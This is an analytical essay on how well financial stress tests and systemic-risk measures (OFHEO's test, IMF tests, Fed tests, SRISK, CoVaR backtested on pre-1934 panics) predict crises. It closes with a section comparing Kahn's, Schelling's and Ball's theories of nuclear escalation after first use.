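The test covered only the mortgages that the companies already had. More than half of the companies' loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not include them, however good its equations. Frame and colleagues ran an improved version of the test with the actual crash as the scenario. It still implied that the companies could have survived the same crash with no capital at all if it had come two years earlier, a result the researchers rightly don't believe.

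In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, advised OFHEO to leave future loans out of the stress test because any assumption about them would be "inherently speculative". But leaving them out amounts to assuming that the company stops lending, which is also speculative and almost certainly wrong. Testing a range of assumptions about new loans would at least have shown how much the result depended on them.

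### Why OFHEO left the equations alone

The law required OFHEO to take public comments on the test and to publish it in enough detail for anyone with the data to run it. OFHEO's acting director said in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box", and the agency published every equation and parameter. Any important change then meant another round of drafting, comment and publication.

Proposing changes also meant a fight with two powerful companies. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its 2005 budget included a provision withholding the money until its director was replaced. Frame and colleagues think OFHEO's staff would naturally have been reluctant to propose changes that might hurt the companies.

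Full publication also let the companies see which risks the test would miss. The equations, for example, treated a loan without proof of income like any other loan. Such loans rose from almost none of the companies' recorded new mortgages before 2002 to about 10 percent in 2003. This is weak evidence that the companies exploited the test, because the rise may only reflect better record-keeping, and knowing whether a loan had proof of income added little to the accuracy of the forecasts. But the companies could have exploited it, a problem seismologists don't face because a forecast doesn't change how a fault behaves.

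### Forty-three banking crises

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are only one case, and their regulator was unusually weak. *Macro stress tests and crises* (Alfaro and Drehmann, 2009) looks at stress tests of whole banking systems and pools 43 banking crises in 30 countries, from Britain's in 1974 to those of 2007 and 2008. Between 2005 and the first half of 2007, more than a third of these countries published results from such tests as part of an International Monetary Fund (IMF) programme. The overwhelming majority concluded that their banks were robust even in very severe conditions.

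Alfaro and Drehmann took economic growth as a summary of the state of each country's economy. For each crisis they fitted a simple equation to the country's growth, using only data from before the crisis:

growth = constant + a × previous growth + surprise

Some versions of the equation predicted growth from its previous two values. The stress scenario repeated the largest shortfall from the equation's predictions in the country's own past. If that shortfall was three points, the test imposed it again a year before the crisis began and calculated what would follow. The largest drop in growth in the test was then compared with the largest drop in the real crisis.

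Their results point to three weaknesses. The most basic is that most stress tests start with a recession and estimate its effect on banks, but many crises don't start with one. Only just over half of the 43 crises followed poor economic conditions, even though these were defined broadly enough to include a sharp drop in growth, unusually volatile growth, or three years of growth averaging below 2 percent. In the four countries whose crises began in 2007, growth stayed around 2.5 percent until half a year after the crisis started. The recession came afterwards, and the banks' troubles may well have helped cause it.

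The scenarios were also too mild. In about two thirds of the crises, the worst surprise in the country's history produced a smaller drop in growth than the crisis did:

| Crises | Number | Scenario milder than the real crisis |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| Before 2007 | 32 | 56% |
| 2007 and 2008 | 11 | 100% |
| After three years of growth above 2 percent on average | 29 | 83% |
| After three years of growth below 2 percent on average | 14 | 36% |

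The last two rows show that the scenarios were usually severe enough when the economy was already weak, but usually too mild after good years, when a warning would have been most useful.

These percentages cover only periods that ended in a crisis, so they don't show how often the same method would have produced a scenario far worse than the recession that came, or a recession when none came. They are good evidence that the worst event on record is a poor guide to how bad a crisis will be, but a supervisor can't use them to decide how severe a scenario should be. A supervisor who doubled the severity of every scenario would do better on this table but might demand far too much capital in normal times.

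The remaining weakness is that equations fitted to ordinary years stop working in a crisis. In 28 of the 43 cases, growth departed from the fitted equation by a statistically significant amount (at the 10 percent level) for at least four quarters in a row around the crisis. This happened in 10 of the 11 crises of 2007 and 2008. Such departures are to be expected, because in a panic depositors withdraw their money, banks stop lending to one another, and governments step in with untried measures. The gap between two interest rates that is used to measure banks' trust in one another had stayed between 0.10 and 0.15 percentage points before August 2007, but later rose above 3 points. Alfaro and Drehmann remark that a test that assumed such a gap would have seemed implausible beforehand.

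But the evidence that the equations broke down is partly the same as the evidence that the scenarios were too mild. In a model with only one variable, a very large shock and a change in how the economy works look much the same, because in both cases growth falls further than the equation can explain. The default data for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are better evidence that relationships change, because the effect of a small down payment quadrupled in an analysis that accounted for house prices separately. Alfaro and Drehmann expect that more realistic models would do no better than theirs. Such models can have hundreds of equations, and all of them would have to keep working in the crisis.

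### A poor alarm

In an assessment of Iceland's banks published on 19 August 2008, the IMF wrote that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient". The list of crises that Alfaro and Drehmann used dates the start of Iceland's banking crisis to the same quarter. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis quote the IMF's sentence at the start of *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (2012) and say they know of no stress test of a whole banking system that identified the growing danger before the financial crisis.

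If nearly every banking system passes a stress test, whether sound or fragile, a pass is almost no evidence of soundness. Suppose 98 percent of sound systems and 95 percent of fragile ones pass. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.97 for fragility, so someone who thought a system had a 20 percent chance of being fragile should still put the chance above 19 percent after it passes.

Borio and colleagues give two reasons why so few systems failed the tests. The equations usually assumed that doubling a shock would roughly double the damage, and they left out how trouble at one bank spreads to others and back to the economy. As a result, they write, "No matter how hard one shook the box, little would drop out." An ordinary shock can bring down a fragile system, but in these models only an enormous shock could do much harm.

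Their other reason is that banks look healthiest just before a crisis. In a boom, profits are high, few borrowers default, and rising prices make debts look small compared with the assets behind them. The test starts from these figures. Measures built from market prices, including share prices, have a similar problem. Even if a test finds a weakness, bankers and officials are least willing to listen during a boom.

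Borio and colleagues illustrate the danger of substitute evidence with securities backed by American mortgages and other loans. These securities were too new to have been through a crash, so before the crisis people often assumed that they would behave like corporate bonds with the same credit rating. Their stress test, which starts from February 2007, makes the same assumption. It uses the highest default rates ever seen for corporate bonds of each rating, essentially those of the Great Depression, and cuts the price of everything that doesn't default by three times the worst annual loss since 1990. Even with assumptions this severe, the test greatly underestimated the losses for every rating except the highest, AAA, because corporate bonds were the wrong substitute.

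Stress tests are more useful once a crisis has begun, because everyone can see which loans are in trouble, the starting figures are already bad, and people take severe scenarios seriously. Borio and colleagues conclude that tests can then help officials decide how much capital the banks need and which banks to close. The table of 43 crises supports them on the severity of scenarios, which were severe enough in 64 percent of the cases that followed years of weak growth. Borio and colleagues also think that tests are useful in calmer times for getting bank managers, economists and supervisors to discuss the same risks, as long as nobody treats the results as conclusive.

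### Tests since 2009

The best-known success of stress testing came during the crisis, in February 2009, when the US government announced a test of the country's 19 largest banking companies. According to a speech defending stress testing published by the Federal Reserve (2025), the US central bank, a further severe fall in house prices was an essential part of the scenario because investors were most worried about losses on housing. Supervisors estimated each bank's losses, told it how much capital it needed, and published the results. In *Statement on Stress Test Proposal* (2025), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr credits the test with restoring confidence and getting banks to lend again.

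That success doesn't show that the loss estimates were accurate. Any bank that fell short and couldn't raise the money from investors could get it from the Treasury, which Frame and colleagues call critical to the test's credibility. Even if the estimates were wrong, investors could be confident in the banks because the government had promised to cover the shortfall.

Supervisors can answer the criticisms of the older tests by pointing out that the new ones are harsher and that banks have to hold capital according to the results. In the Federal Reserve's yearly test, unemployment rises to at least 10 percent while the prices of houses, shares and commercial property fall. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the rule for the resulting requirement, which supervisors call the stress capital buffer:

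buffer = the larger of 2.5 percent and (projected fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of dividends)

The capital ratio is a bank's capital divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. If a bank's ratio would fall by 3 percentage points in the scenario and its dividends come to 0.5 points, it needs a ratio 3.5 points above the ordinary minimum.

The harsher scenario addresses a weakness in the earlier tests, but the link to capital is a smaller improvement. OFHEO's test also set a capital requirement, and for years that requirement was lower than the ordinary legal minimum. A test makes banks safer only if it requires more capital than they would otherwise hold, and whether it does depends on its equations.

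The new tests' predictions also remain largely untested, because the scenario they apply to has not fully occurred. Unemployment rose above 10 percent in the spring of 2020, but house prices kept rising and the government gave households and businesses enormous support. The large banks' survival in 2020 is therefore only weak evidence that they would survive the full scenario.

### March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, and Signature Bank followed two days later. The economy was not in recession, and unemployment was below 4 percent. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. The Federal Reserve then raised its main rate by about four and a half percentage points in a year, which made those bonds worth much less. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth about 80 percent of its face value once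 similar new bonds pay 4 percent. When the bank sold bonds at a loss, frightened depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day.

Silicon Valley Bank wasn't due for its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. The test would probably have missed the problem anyway, because its main scenario was a deep recession in which interest rates fall, and falling rates make old bonds more valuable. The bank failures don't refute the test, because the recession it assumed had not happened. They do show that passing a test is little evidence that a bank can survive a danger the scenario leaves out.

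Changing the scenario would not have been enough. The Levy Economics Institute argues that the test counts the extra income banks earn when rates are high but misses much of the loss in the value of their assets. Under some accounting rules, a fall in a bond's price doesn't reduce a bank's official capital until the bank sells the bond. Equations built on those figures could therefore show a bank getting stronger in a scenario with high interest rates. The equations also need to account for when depositors will run, since a bank that can keep its bonds until they mature gets its money back.

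Supervisors have widened the range of scenarios. *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*, a summary of Barr's views, mentions stagflation (high inflation in a weak economy) and the failure of large financial companies that aren't banks. But the Levy Economics Institute finds that the scenario used to set capital still has rates falling as unemployment rises. It also doubts that a recent improvement in the results means much. The projected fall in the large banks' capital ratio shrank from 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test to 1.6 in 2026, because the test projected higher revenues, not lower losses, and higher long-term interest rates accounted for much of the increase in revenues. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell 2026) reports that this was the smallest decline since the Federal Reserve reformed the test in 2020. The banks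 may be safer, but a test that misses part of the cost of high interest rates would give good results even if they weren't.

### Publishing the models

The Federal Reserve is now moving to open its stress-test models to the public, as OFHEO did. For years it did not disclose much of the detail of its models, and in December 2024 bank lobby groups sued for more say in them. In October 2025 its board proposed to publish the models and scenarios for public comment. Stephen Miran, then a governor, supported the plan in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He argued that the test had been obscure from the start and had never faced the scrutiny that disclosure would bring.

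Barr voted against it. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) warned of an "ossified exercise" that banks would learn to game and that would give "illusory comfort". American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks* reports that he cited the test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a precedent. In February 2026 the board kept banks' capital buffers at their existing levels while the models were open for comment. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) took this as a sign that the stagnation had begun, though one pause during a change of rules is weak evidence for that.

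Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the board adopted the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. The Federal Reserve will ask for comments every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. From 2028 it will also base each bank's buffer on the average of the bank's last two tests. Bao Yilong (2026), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the Federal Reserve expects this to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much changing their overall level. Averaging also delays the full effect of a worse result on the buffer. If a bank's projected decline rose from 1.6 points one year to 2.8 the next, the average would be 2.2, so only half of the increase would count in the first year.

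Miran has a good point about scrutiny, since Frame and colleagues could show what was wrong with OFHEO's equations only because OFHEO had published them. But they did so seven years after the companies failed, and publication had helped keep the equations from changing. The Federal Reserve is in a stronger position than OFHEO was, because it doesn't depend on Congress for its budget and oversees more than two companies. Barr's worry is still reasonable, because large banks have plenty of money to lobby and a strong incentive to oppose changes that raise their requirements.

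Earthquake forecasters partly solve this problem by freezing the program that makes the daily forecasts rather than the numbers. A bank supervisor could likewise publish a rule for re-estimating the equations every year and take comments on the rule instead of on each new set of numbers. Such a rule would have removed about half of OFHEO's error after 2006. It would not have added a variable that nobody had thought of, nor would it stop banks from moving into whatever the published equations treat as safe. To prevent that, supervisors would need to keep some scenarios secret until the banks could no longer change their portfolios, or run extra tests that the banks couldn't prepare for.

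## Measures of systemic risk tested on old bank panics

Official stress tests rely partly on data that only supervisors can see. After 2008, economists looked for simpler measures of systemic risk, the danger that losses will spread until the financial system stops working. Two of the best known are SRISK and CoVaR, which anyone can calculate from share prices and published accounts. SRISK estimates how much capital a bank would lack if the stock market crashed. CoVaR estimates how much worse the whole system's losses could be if a particular bank were in trouble. Both are conditional theories that can be calculated on an ordinary day, when the market hasn't crashed and the bank isn't in trouble.

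### SRISK

Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, start from the rule that a bank's equity, here the market value of its shares, should be at least a fixed share k of its debt and equity combined. They set k at 8 percent. SRISK is the amount by which the bank would miss this target after a crash:

SRISK = k × debt − (1 − k) × equity × (1 − expected loss in a crash)

Suppose a bank has debts of $900 billion and equity of $100 billion, and its shares are expected to lose half their value in a crash. The first term is 8 percent of $900 billion, or $72 billion. The second is 92 percent of the remaining $50 billion of equity, or $46 billion. The bank would be $26 billion short of capital in the crash, although today it has $20 billion more than the rule requires.

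The estimated shortfall depends heavily on k. If k were 5.5 percent instead of 8, the same bank would be about $2 billion short, and if k were 20 percent, it would be $140 billion short. But Brownlees and Engle found that the banks' rankings were stable for reasonable values of k.

The expected loss is the hard part to estimate, because there may be no recent crash to measure it from. Brownlees and Engle define a crash as a fall of more than 10 percent in the stock market within a month. They fit a statistical model to daily returns to describe how volatile the bank's shares and the market are and how closely the two move together. They then use the model to simulate thousands of months, each made up of 22 daily movements with shocks drawn from those of past days. Finally, they average the bank's losses over the simulated months in which the market falls by more than 10 percent.

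The loss in a crash is therefore an extrapolation, mostly from ordinary trading days. The model lets volatility jump after bad days, so it doesn't treat a crash as just a larger version of a calm month. But it assumes that the bank's relationship with the market will still follow the fitted pattern during a panic. The formula also assumes that the bank's debt stays the same, and it leaves out off-balance-sheet commitments. Iyengar, Luo and colleagues (2017) object that SRISK relies on share prices without much checking against a company's financial statements.

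### CoVaR

CoVaR builds on value at risk (VaR), a standard measure of how much a bank could lose. A bank's 99 percent weekly VaR is the loss it should exceed in only one week in a hundred. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, ask what the VaR of the whole financial system is when one bank is having such a week. If X is the percentage loss in share value over a week, CoVaR is the number for which

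Pr(X_system ≤ CoVaR, given X_bank = VaR_bank) = 99%

To compare banks, they take the difference between a terrible week for the bank and a median one:

ΔCoVaR = CoVaR (bank at its VaR) − CoVaR (bank at its median)

If the system's one-in-a-hundred loss is 5 percent when the bank has a median week and 12 percent when it has a very bad one, ΔCoVaR is the difference, 7 percentage points. Researchers often call this difference CoVaR too.

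This measure starts from distress at one firm, whereas SRISK starts from a general crisis, so the two can rank firms differently. A venture capital firm, for example, would probably suffer in a general crisis, but its own troubles would hardly affect anyone else.

Adrian and Brunnermeier estimate CoVaR by fitting a line to weekly data on a bank's losses and the system's losses, so that 99 percent of weeks fall below it. CoVaR is the system's loss on that line when the bank's loss equals its VaR. The line's position depends on very few weeks. The longest record in their data has 2,209 weeks, of which only 22 are in the worst 1 percent. The average firm has 736 weeks, of which about seven are. They also stress that the measure isn't causal. Two banks that own the same bad loans will get into trouble together, even if neither harms the other.

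### Who and when in 2008

Brownlees and Engle calculated SRISK for large American financial companies each month, using only the data available at the time. By the first quarter of 2005, the top contributors already included Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accounted for more than 40 percent of the total, while both were passing their official stress test every quarter. Their large debts explain much of this, so simply comparing debt with equity would probably have singled them out as well. The ranking missed Citigroup and the insurer AIG. Brownlees and Engle report that both appeared to have enough capital until July 2007 but became two of the largest contributors during the crisis.

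Total SRISK gave much less warning. It stayed near $100 billion from January 2005 to July 2007, quadrupled in about six months, and peaked at about $800 billion in September 2008. Trouble in the mortgage market was already becoming apparent by the time SRISK began to rise. Increases in SRISK came before falls in industrial production and rises in unemployment, but the data cover only 2003 to 2012, so this pattern may largely reflect one crisis.

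Adrian and Brunnermeier tested something closer to a warning model built on earlier crises. Because current prices are misleading in calm markets, their model predicts a company's future CoVaR from its size, its debts, its reliance on short-term borrowing and the state of the markets. The data began in 1971 and included the crash of 1987 and the crisis of 1998. With data up to the end of 2006, the model predicted more than a third of the differences in CoVaR between companies during the crisis of 2007 to 2009.

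That result is respectable, but it is a weak test of whether the model predicted the crisis. The model predicted a later estimate of CoVaR, not losses or failures, and it compared companies with one another without predicting when the crisis would come. The test was also a backtest. The first version of the paper came out on 5 September 2008, more than a year after the trouble began, so its authors could choose their predictors with some knowledge of what was going wrong.

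Ranking banks is easier than predicting when a crisis will come because an error that affects all banks alike largely cancels out when they are compared. If the formula understates every bank's expected loss by half, total SRISK will be far too low, but the order of the banks may hardly change. The failure to date a crisis early counts against using total SRISK as an alarm, but it doesn't refute SRISK's conditional claim, because the formula assumes a crash and doesn't estimate how likely one is.

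### Eight panics in New York

Measures designed after 2008 need testing on crises their designers did not have in mind. Modern banking crises in the United States are too rare for this, but panics were frequent before the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) began insuring deposits in the 1930s. Brownlees, Chabot and colleagues rebuilt the data needed to calculate both measures for that earlier period in *Back to the Future* (2018).

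Members of the New York Clearing House, an association of the city's banks, published weekly balance sheets in newspapers. The researchers collected the figures published between 1866 and 1933 for 132 institutions, and matched 92 of these with share prices copied by hand from a financial weekly. New York was a sensible choice because banks across the country kept reserves there. The data cover the panics of 1873, 1884, 1890, 1893, 1907, 1914, 1921 and 1931, although many historians leave out 1921 because it was mild.

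Without deposit insurance, people withdrew their money from banks they thought would fail. Brownlees and colleagues therefore measured each bank's distress by the largest fall in its deposits during the panic, as a share of all such falls. They calculated SRISK and CoVaR from data ending one, three and six months before each panic began, and compared them with five ordinary measures:

- leverage, or debt divided by equity
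- size
- the volatility of the bank's shares
- beta, which shows how strongly a bank's shares move with those of other banks
- the bank's own VaR.

The null hypothesis was that SRISK and CoVaR add nothing to these five. At six months, the results for 371 combinations of bank and panic were:

| Measures used | Variation in deposit losses explained |
|---|---|
| CoVaR alone | 6% |
| SRISK alone | 24% |
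| CoVaR with the five ordinary measures | 13% |
| SRISK with the five ordinary measures | 27% |

SRISK passed this test at one, three and six months. CoVaR passed only weakly at six months and failed at one and three, unless the researchers left out the bank's own VaR, which contains much of the same information. In 1873 the Fourth National Bank had the highest SRISK and went on to lose the most deposits, about a quarter of the total. In 1907 the Mechanics and Traders Bank lost the most, having ranked eighth by SRISK, 21st by CoVaR and third by its own VaR.

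The test favours SRISK because both SRISK and the dollars withdrawn in a panic tend to rise with a bank's deposits. Deposits are debt, which raises SRISK, and if depositors took a fifth of the money out of every bank, the banks with the most deposits would lose the most dollars. Controlling for size and leverage reduces this problem but may not remove it. When Brownlees and colleagues looked at the panics one by one, size alone ranked the banks about as well as either measure. The result is still useful to a supervisor who wants to know where the largest withdrawals will be, but it is weaker evidence that SRISK identifies fragile banks rather than just big ones.

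The measures did much worse at predicting when deposits would fall across the whole system. Adding CoVaR to a one-month-ahead forecast based on past deposits raised the share of variation explained by 2.4 percentage points, and adding SRISK raised it by 0.3. Both measures worked in ordinary recessions but not in expansions, which suggests that they detect general deterioration more than a coming panic. The researchers conclude that "it appears we have made little progress" on predicting when the next crisis will come.

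There is also far less evidence about timing, because each panic allows dozens of comparisons between banks but gives only one date to predict, and there were only eight panics. The 371 observations aren't independent, since all the banks in one panic faced the same shock, but they still test the ranking of banks much better than eight dates can test warnings of a panic.

SRISK also predicts the size of the capital shortfall, which Brownlees and colleagues compared with the capital that banks actually lacked at the end of each panic. In five of the eight, every extra dollar of predicted shortfall went with roughly two dollars of actual shortfall. The scenario may be at fault rather than the formula, because they assumed a fall in bank shares of at least 10 percent and the real falls may have been larger. In 1931, predicted and actual shortfalls rose together almost dollar for dollar, possibly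 because the formula used the previous five years of data, which included the crash of 1929. One case isn't enough to establish that including a recent crash improves the predictions.

### How far 1907 can stand in for today

The best argument for using old panics is that nobody could have designed the measures to fit them, because the data didn't exist in usable form. In those panics, as in modern ones, people who could demand their money at once did so, and the banks couldn't sell their assets fast enough to pay them. Shareholders in 1907 knew they would bear any losses, so they had good reason to watch the banks closely. If share prices reveal weak banks under such different laws, the method probably doesn't depend on conditions peculiar to 2008.

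But deposit insurance changed which banks are fragile. Before it, deposits were the funding most likely to be withdrawn in a panic, whereas regulators now treat them as among the safest. Large uninsured deposits can still leave quickly, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, but a modern crisis may start in other kinds of short-term borrowing. Brownlees and colleagues found that ranking banks by leverage was almost never a good guide to the runs, and inferred that regulators shouldn't rely on capital requirements alone. That may be good advice, but the old runs are poor evidence for it, because the researchers themselves link those runs more to cash and deposit funding than to bad assets.

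The sample also left out the source of the 1907 panic, which began in trust companies. These did much the same business as banks under looser rules. Depositors moved money from the trusts into Clearing House banks, so a supervisor watching those banks would have thought the system fairly stable. Today, a measure that covers only listed banks could likewise miss a run on unlisted lenders.

Other problems come from the data. In five of the eight panics, the Clearing House stopped publishing individual banks' figures for some months, which hid some of the withdrawals the test was meant to measure. Share prices are four weeks apart for most of the period, so a five-year window contains about 65 observations, compared with more than a thousand with daily prices. The researchers had to replace the modern model of daily returns with a straight-line relationship between each bank's shares and an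 index of bank shares. They also admit that SRISK's assumption of fixed debt is clearly false for banks whose depositors were withdrawing their money. The poor results may therefore be partly due to the data, and the good results come from a simplified version of SRISK.

The researchers didn't fix the settings in advance either. Their 2015 draft, *Backtesting Systemic Risk Measures During Historical Bank Runs*, used data up to 1925, a required capital share of 10 percent and a crash of 20 percent, and called the measures "remarkably useful" for alerting regulators to risky banks. By 2018 they had changed the share to 20 percent and the crash to 10 percent, and their verdict was more mixed. A prospective test wouldn't have allowed these changes, although revising a draft is normal and the later tests are more thorough.

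A rough calculation shows how much weaker evidence becomes when old events stand in for new ones. Suppose the good ranking result had a 90 percent chance of appearing if SRISK works on old banks and an 18 percent chance if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 5. Suppose also that a measure that works on modern banks has an 80 percent chance of working on old ones, and that a measure that fails on modern banks has a 50 percent chance. The result would then have about a 76 percent chance of appearing if SRISK works today and a 54 percent chance if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio for modern banks is only 1.4. More data from 1907 could raise it to at most 1.6, because the data wouldn't reduce the doubt about how closely the two periods resemble each other.

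### A comparison with official stress tests

Modern evidence can help with that doubt. *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests* (Acharya, Engle and Pierret, 2013) compared official tests in the United States and Europe with a version of SRISK that assumes a 40 percent fall in the stock market. The two methods ranked banks' total losses similarly, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.85 in five official tests from 2009 to 2013 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). Acharya and colleagues also report that both sets of projected losses corresponded well to the losses that followed when conditions worsened.

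In Europe, the agreement disappeared when the official tests subtracted banks' projected revenue from their losses. The correlation was −0.30 in the 2010 tests and −0.48 in the 2011 tests, so banks with larger net losses in the official tests tended to have smaller losses according to market prices.

The stress test and SRISK differed even more on how much capital banks needed. The European test of 2011 compared capital with risk-weighted assets, a total in which assets count for less if the rules treat them as safe. Measured this way, the combined shortfall of 53 banks was €1.2 billion. When Acharya and colleagues used the same projected losses but set required capital as a share of total assets, the shortfall was €390 billion, and the correlation with SRISK rose from −0.79 to 0.68. Some of this increase was to be expected, because SRISK also sets required capital as a share of total assets.

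Acharya and colleagues conclude that European banks had too little capital before the sovereign debt crisis, when investors doubted that several governments could repay their debts. Their evidence against the risk weights is strong, because the official test projected reasonable losses but the capital it required proved inadequate. This evidence doesn't show that €390 billion was the right amount, because that figure depends on the required share of capital, which supervisors have to set by deciding how severe a crash banks should be able to survive.

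## Theories of escalation after the first use of a nuclear weapon

Economists could test SRISK on the panic of 1907, but nuclear strategists have no past cases on which to test their theories about what happens after first use. First use here means the first detonation of a nuclear weapon in a conflict, and fighting between two nuclear-armed countries has never reached that point. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) calls much of what people think they know about nuclear escalation "untested theory" that rests on Cold War assumptions.

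Three theories have shaped the debate. Herman Kahn thought leaders might be able to stop a nuclear war at many points short of total destruction. Thomas Schelling saw it as a contest in which both sides raise a risk that neither fully controls. Desmond Ball thought leaders would be unable to keep a war limited because the systems they need to give orders and follow events would fail too early.

### Kahn's ladder

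Kahn was an American strategist who objected to the plans of the 1950s, under which the United States would have answered a Soviet attack by firing nearly everything it had. He told officers of the Strategic Air Command that they had no war plans, only "wargasms". Hanska (2020), in *Rethinking the unthinkable*, describes the alternative Kahn developed, a list of steps between a political quarrel and all-out war. The list had 16 steps in 1962 and 44 in Kahn's book *On Escalation* (1965). A few of the 44 show the range:

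| Rung | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 | A nuclear weapon goes off by accident or without permission, or one side pretends that it did |
| 18 | One side uses a major weapon as a show of force, without obvious damage |
| 21 | One side makes a small local nuclear strike, mainly as a warning |
| 26 | One side hits an empty place in the other's homeland |
| 31 | The two sides trade reprisals, one for one |
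| 39 | The two sides destroy each other's cities one at a time |
| 44 | Both sides fire everything without further thought |

Herman Kahn put the first use of nuclear weapons on rung 15 of his escalation ladder. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect, counts almost thirty ways of using them after that. Kahn argued that a war could stop at any of these.

Herman Kahn describes his escalation ladder as a list of options in a collection of his remarks by the Hudson Institute, the think tank he helped to found, and says leaders need not follow any of the paths up it. He thought countries would probably be extremely cautious after a nuclear exchange, but only if most had reliable command systems and understood the tactics of controlled response. He also thought two or three uses would wear down the belief that nuclear weapons are exceptional, so he considered runaway escalation more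 likely after the second, third or later use than after the first.

Critics doubt that anyone would be calm enough to use the ladder. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, objects that theories like Kahn's rely on people choosing rationally, which few might do once someone had used a nuclear weapon. Hanska calls the hope of control after first use illusory and says that the metaphor of a ladder with separate rungs encourages it. Hanska's warning about the metaphor is fair, but it isn't evidence of how leaders would behave.

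### Schelling's shared risk

Schelling, an economist, argued that a threat to begin a nuclear war is hard to believe when the war would destroy the country making the threat. His answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance", which he illustrated with two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the edge, where both might slip, until the one who minds the danger more gives in.

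A simplified version shows how this would work in a war. In each round, a country can give way or hold out. Holding out carries a chance *p* that events get out of hand and end in general nuclear war, at a loss *L*. The country also thinks there is a chance *q* that its opponent gives way this round, in which case it wins something worth *V*. Leaving later rounds aside, holding out is worth it if

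q × V > p × L

Suppose *p* is 4 percent and *L* is 200. A country that values the prize at 10 should hold out only if it thinks its opponent is more than 80 percent likely to give way. For a country that values the prize at 40, the threshold is only 20 percent. The country that values the prize more can therefore accept more risk, regardless of which has more warheads. But if neither gives way, the chance of general war reaches about one in three after ten rounds at 4 percent each.

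Under this theory, the first use of a nuclear weapon greatly raises the risk of all-out nuclear war, and that added risk matters more than what the weapon destroys. The conflict ends either when one side gives way or in all-out nuclear war.

Kahn's and Schelling's theories differ on how likely the losing side is to escalate. Stein (2023), in *Escalation Management in Ukraine*, reads Schelling's theory as implying that leaders who expect to lose are the most likely to gamble by raising the risk to both sides. Kahn thought that strategists overrated the loser's interest in escalating, since a loser may decide that escalation would only add to its losses.

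### Ball's failing command links

Ball, an Australian strategist, published *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* in 1981, and Lin (1983) condensed it under the same title for an early computer discussion group. The paper argues that a president can order full retaliation by getting one message out once, but that fighting a limited war takes much more communication. The president has to know what has been hit, choose particular targets, reach particular units, hear back from them, and talk to the enemy about stopping, all while bombs are going off.

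Ball examined the American command system part by part. Fixed command posts were at least as vulnerable as missile silos. Command aircraft could escape attack in the air but eventually had to land. Satellite instruments were so sensitive that natural gas flares temporarily blinded two satellites in 1975. The direct line to Moscow had terminals only in the fixed command posts, so an attack on Washington would cut it when it was most needed. Most American equipment also had no protection against the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, a burst of radiation that can induce damaging currents in electronics over a wide area. An attack on the command system with two percent of the Soviet Union's warheads could leave the United States unable to run a coordinated and measured response.

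Leaders who expected to lose contact with their weapons would also be tempted to use them while they still could. Ball concluded that in practice a president would have to choose between large-scale retaliation and no response.

Ball placed the limit of control "beyond the detonation of several tens of nuclear weapons", as quoted in Eureka Street, although people often remember him as claiming that any nuclear war would be uncontrollable. In 1980 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which later published Ball's paper, put the limit at 50 to 100 detonations, according to the newspaper report *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*. In restating the argument, Lin explicitly avoids claiming that one or even a few explosions would bring down the whole system.

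### One detonation would settle little

The three theories are further apart about the fiftieth detonation than about the first:

| Theory | After one detonation | After several dozen |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn | Great caution if command systems are reliable, but a weaker barrier to the next use | Still possible to stop, though runaway escalation is a greater danger |
| Schelling | Higher risk for both sides until one gives way | The same contest, with more risk already run |
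| Ball | Leaders may still be able to control events | Leaders can no longer keep the war limited |

If a country used one nuclear weapon and a ceasefire followed two days later, the result would be consistent with all three theories. A war that stopped in an orderly way after a hundred detonations would be strong evidence against Ball's theory. A single detonation that led to all-out war within hours would be evidence against Kahn's, unless the command systems had been unreliable, because his theory applies only when they are reliable.

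Schelling's theory is the hardest to refute because it is consistent with both an early surrender and a catastrophe, and it doesn't specify how large the risk is in each round. Seismic gap forecasts that give a stretch of coast but no date or probability have the same weakness. The theory may still be the best description of what leaders would be doing.

In *Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, Costlow (2023) makes the most detailed recent case that a nuclear war could stay limited. Costlow argues that this is possible if both sides believe it is, both prefer a limited war to a general one, and at least one can convince the other of this. Costlow also assumes, without studying the question, that command systems keep working, and Ball's whole argument is against that premise. If each of these four premises is 80 percent likely and they are independent, the chance that all hold is 41 percent.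 If nothing is known about how they are related, the chance could be as low as 20 percent.

Many people who think a limited nuclear war is impossible also think that fear of its consequences has kept leaders from starting one. Costlow's best argument is that there is no logical reason for this fear to stop working after the first explosion, when it might be stronger than ever. If frightened leaders respond with "fight or flight", some will choose flight, which here means accepting a settlement. This shows that escalation isn't automatic, but not which response is more likely, and a leader who wants to settle still needs a way to tell the other side.

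### Why 1945 does not test the theories

The United States used two nuclear weapons against Japan in August 1945, and the war ended within days. But Japan had no nuclear weapons, so it could not respond in kind, bargain by raising a shared nuclear risk, climb any part of Kahn's ladder, or put any American command post in danger.

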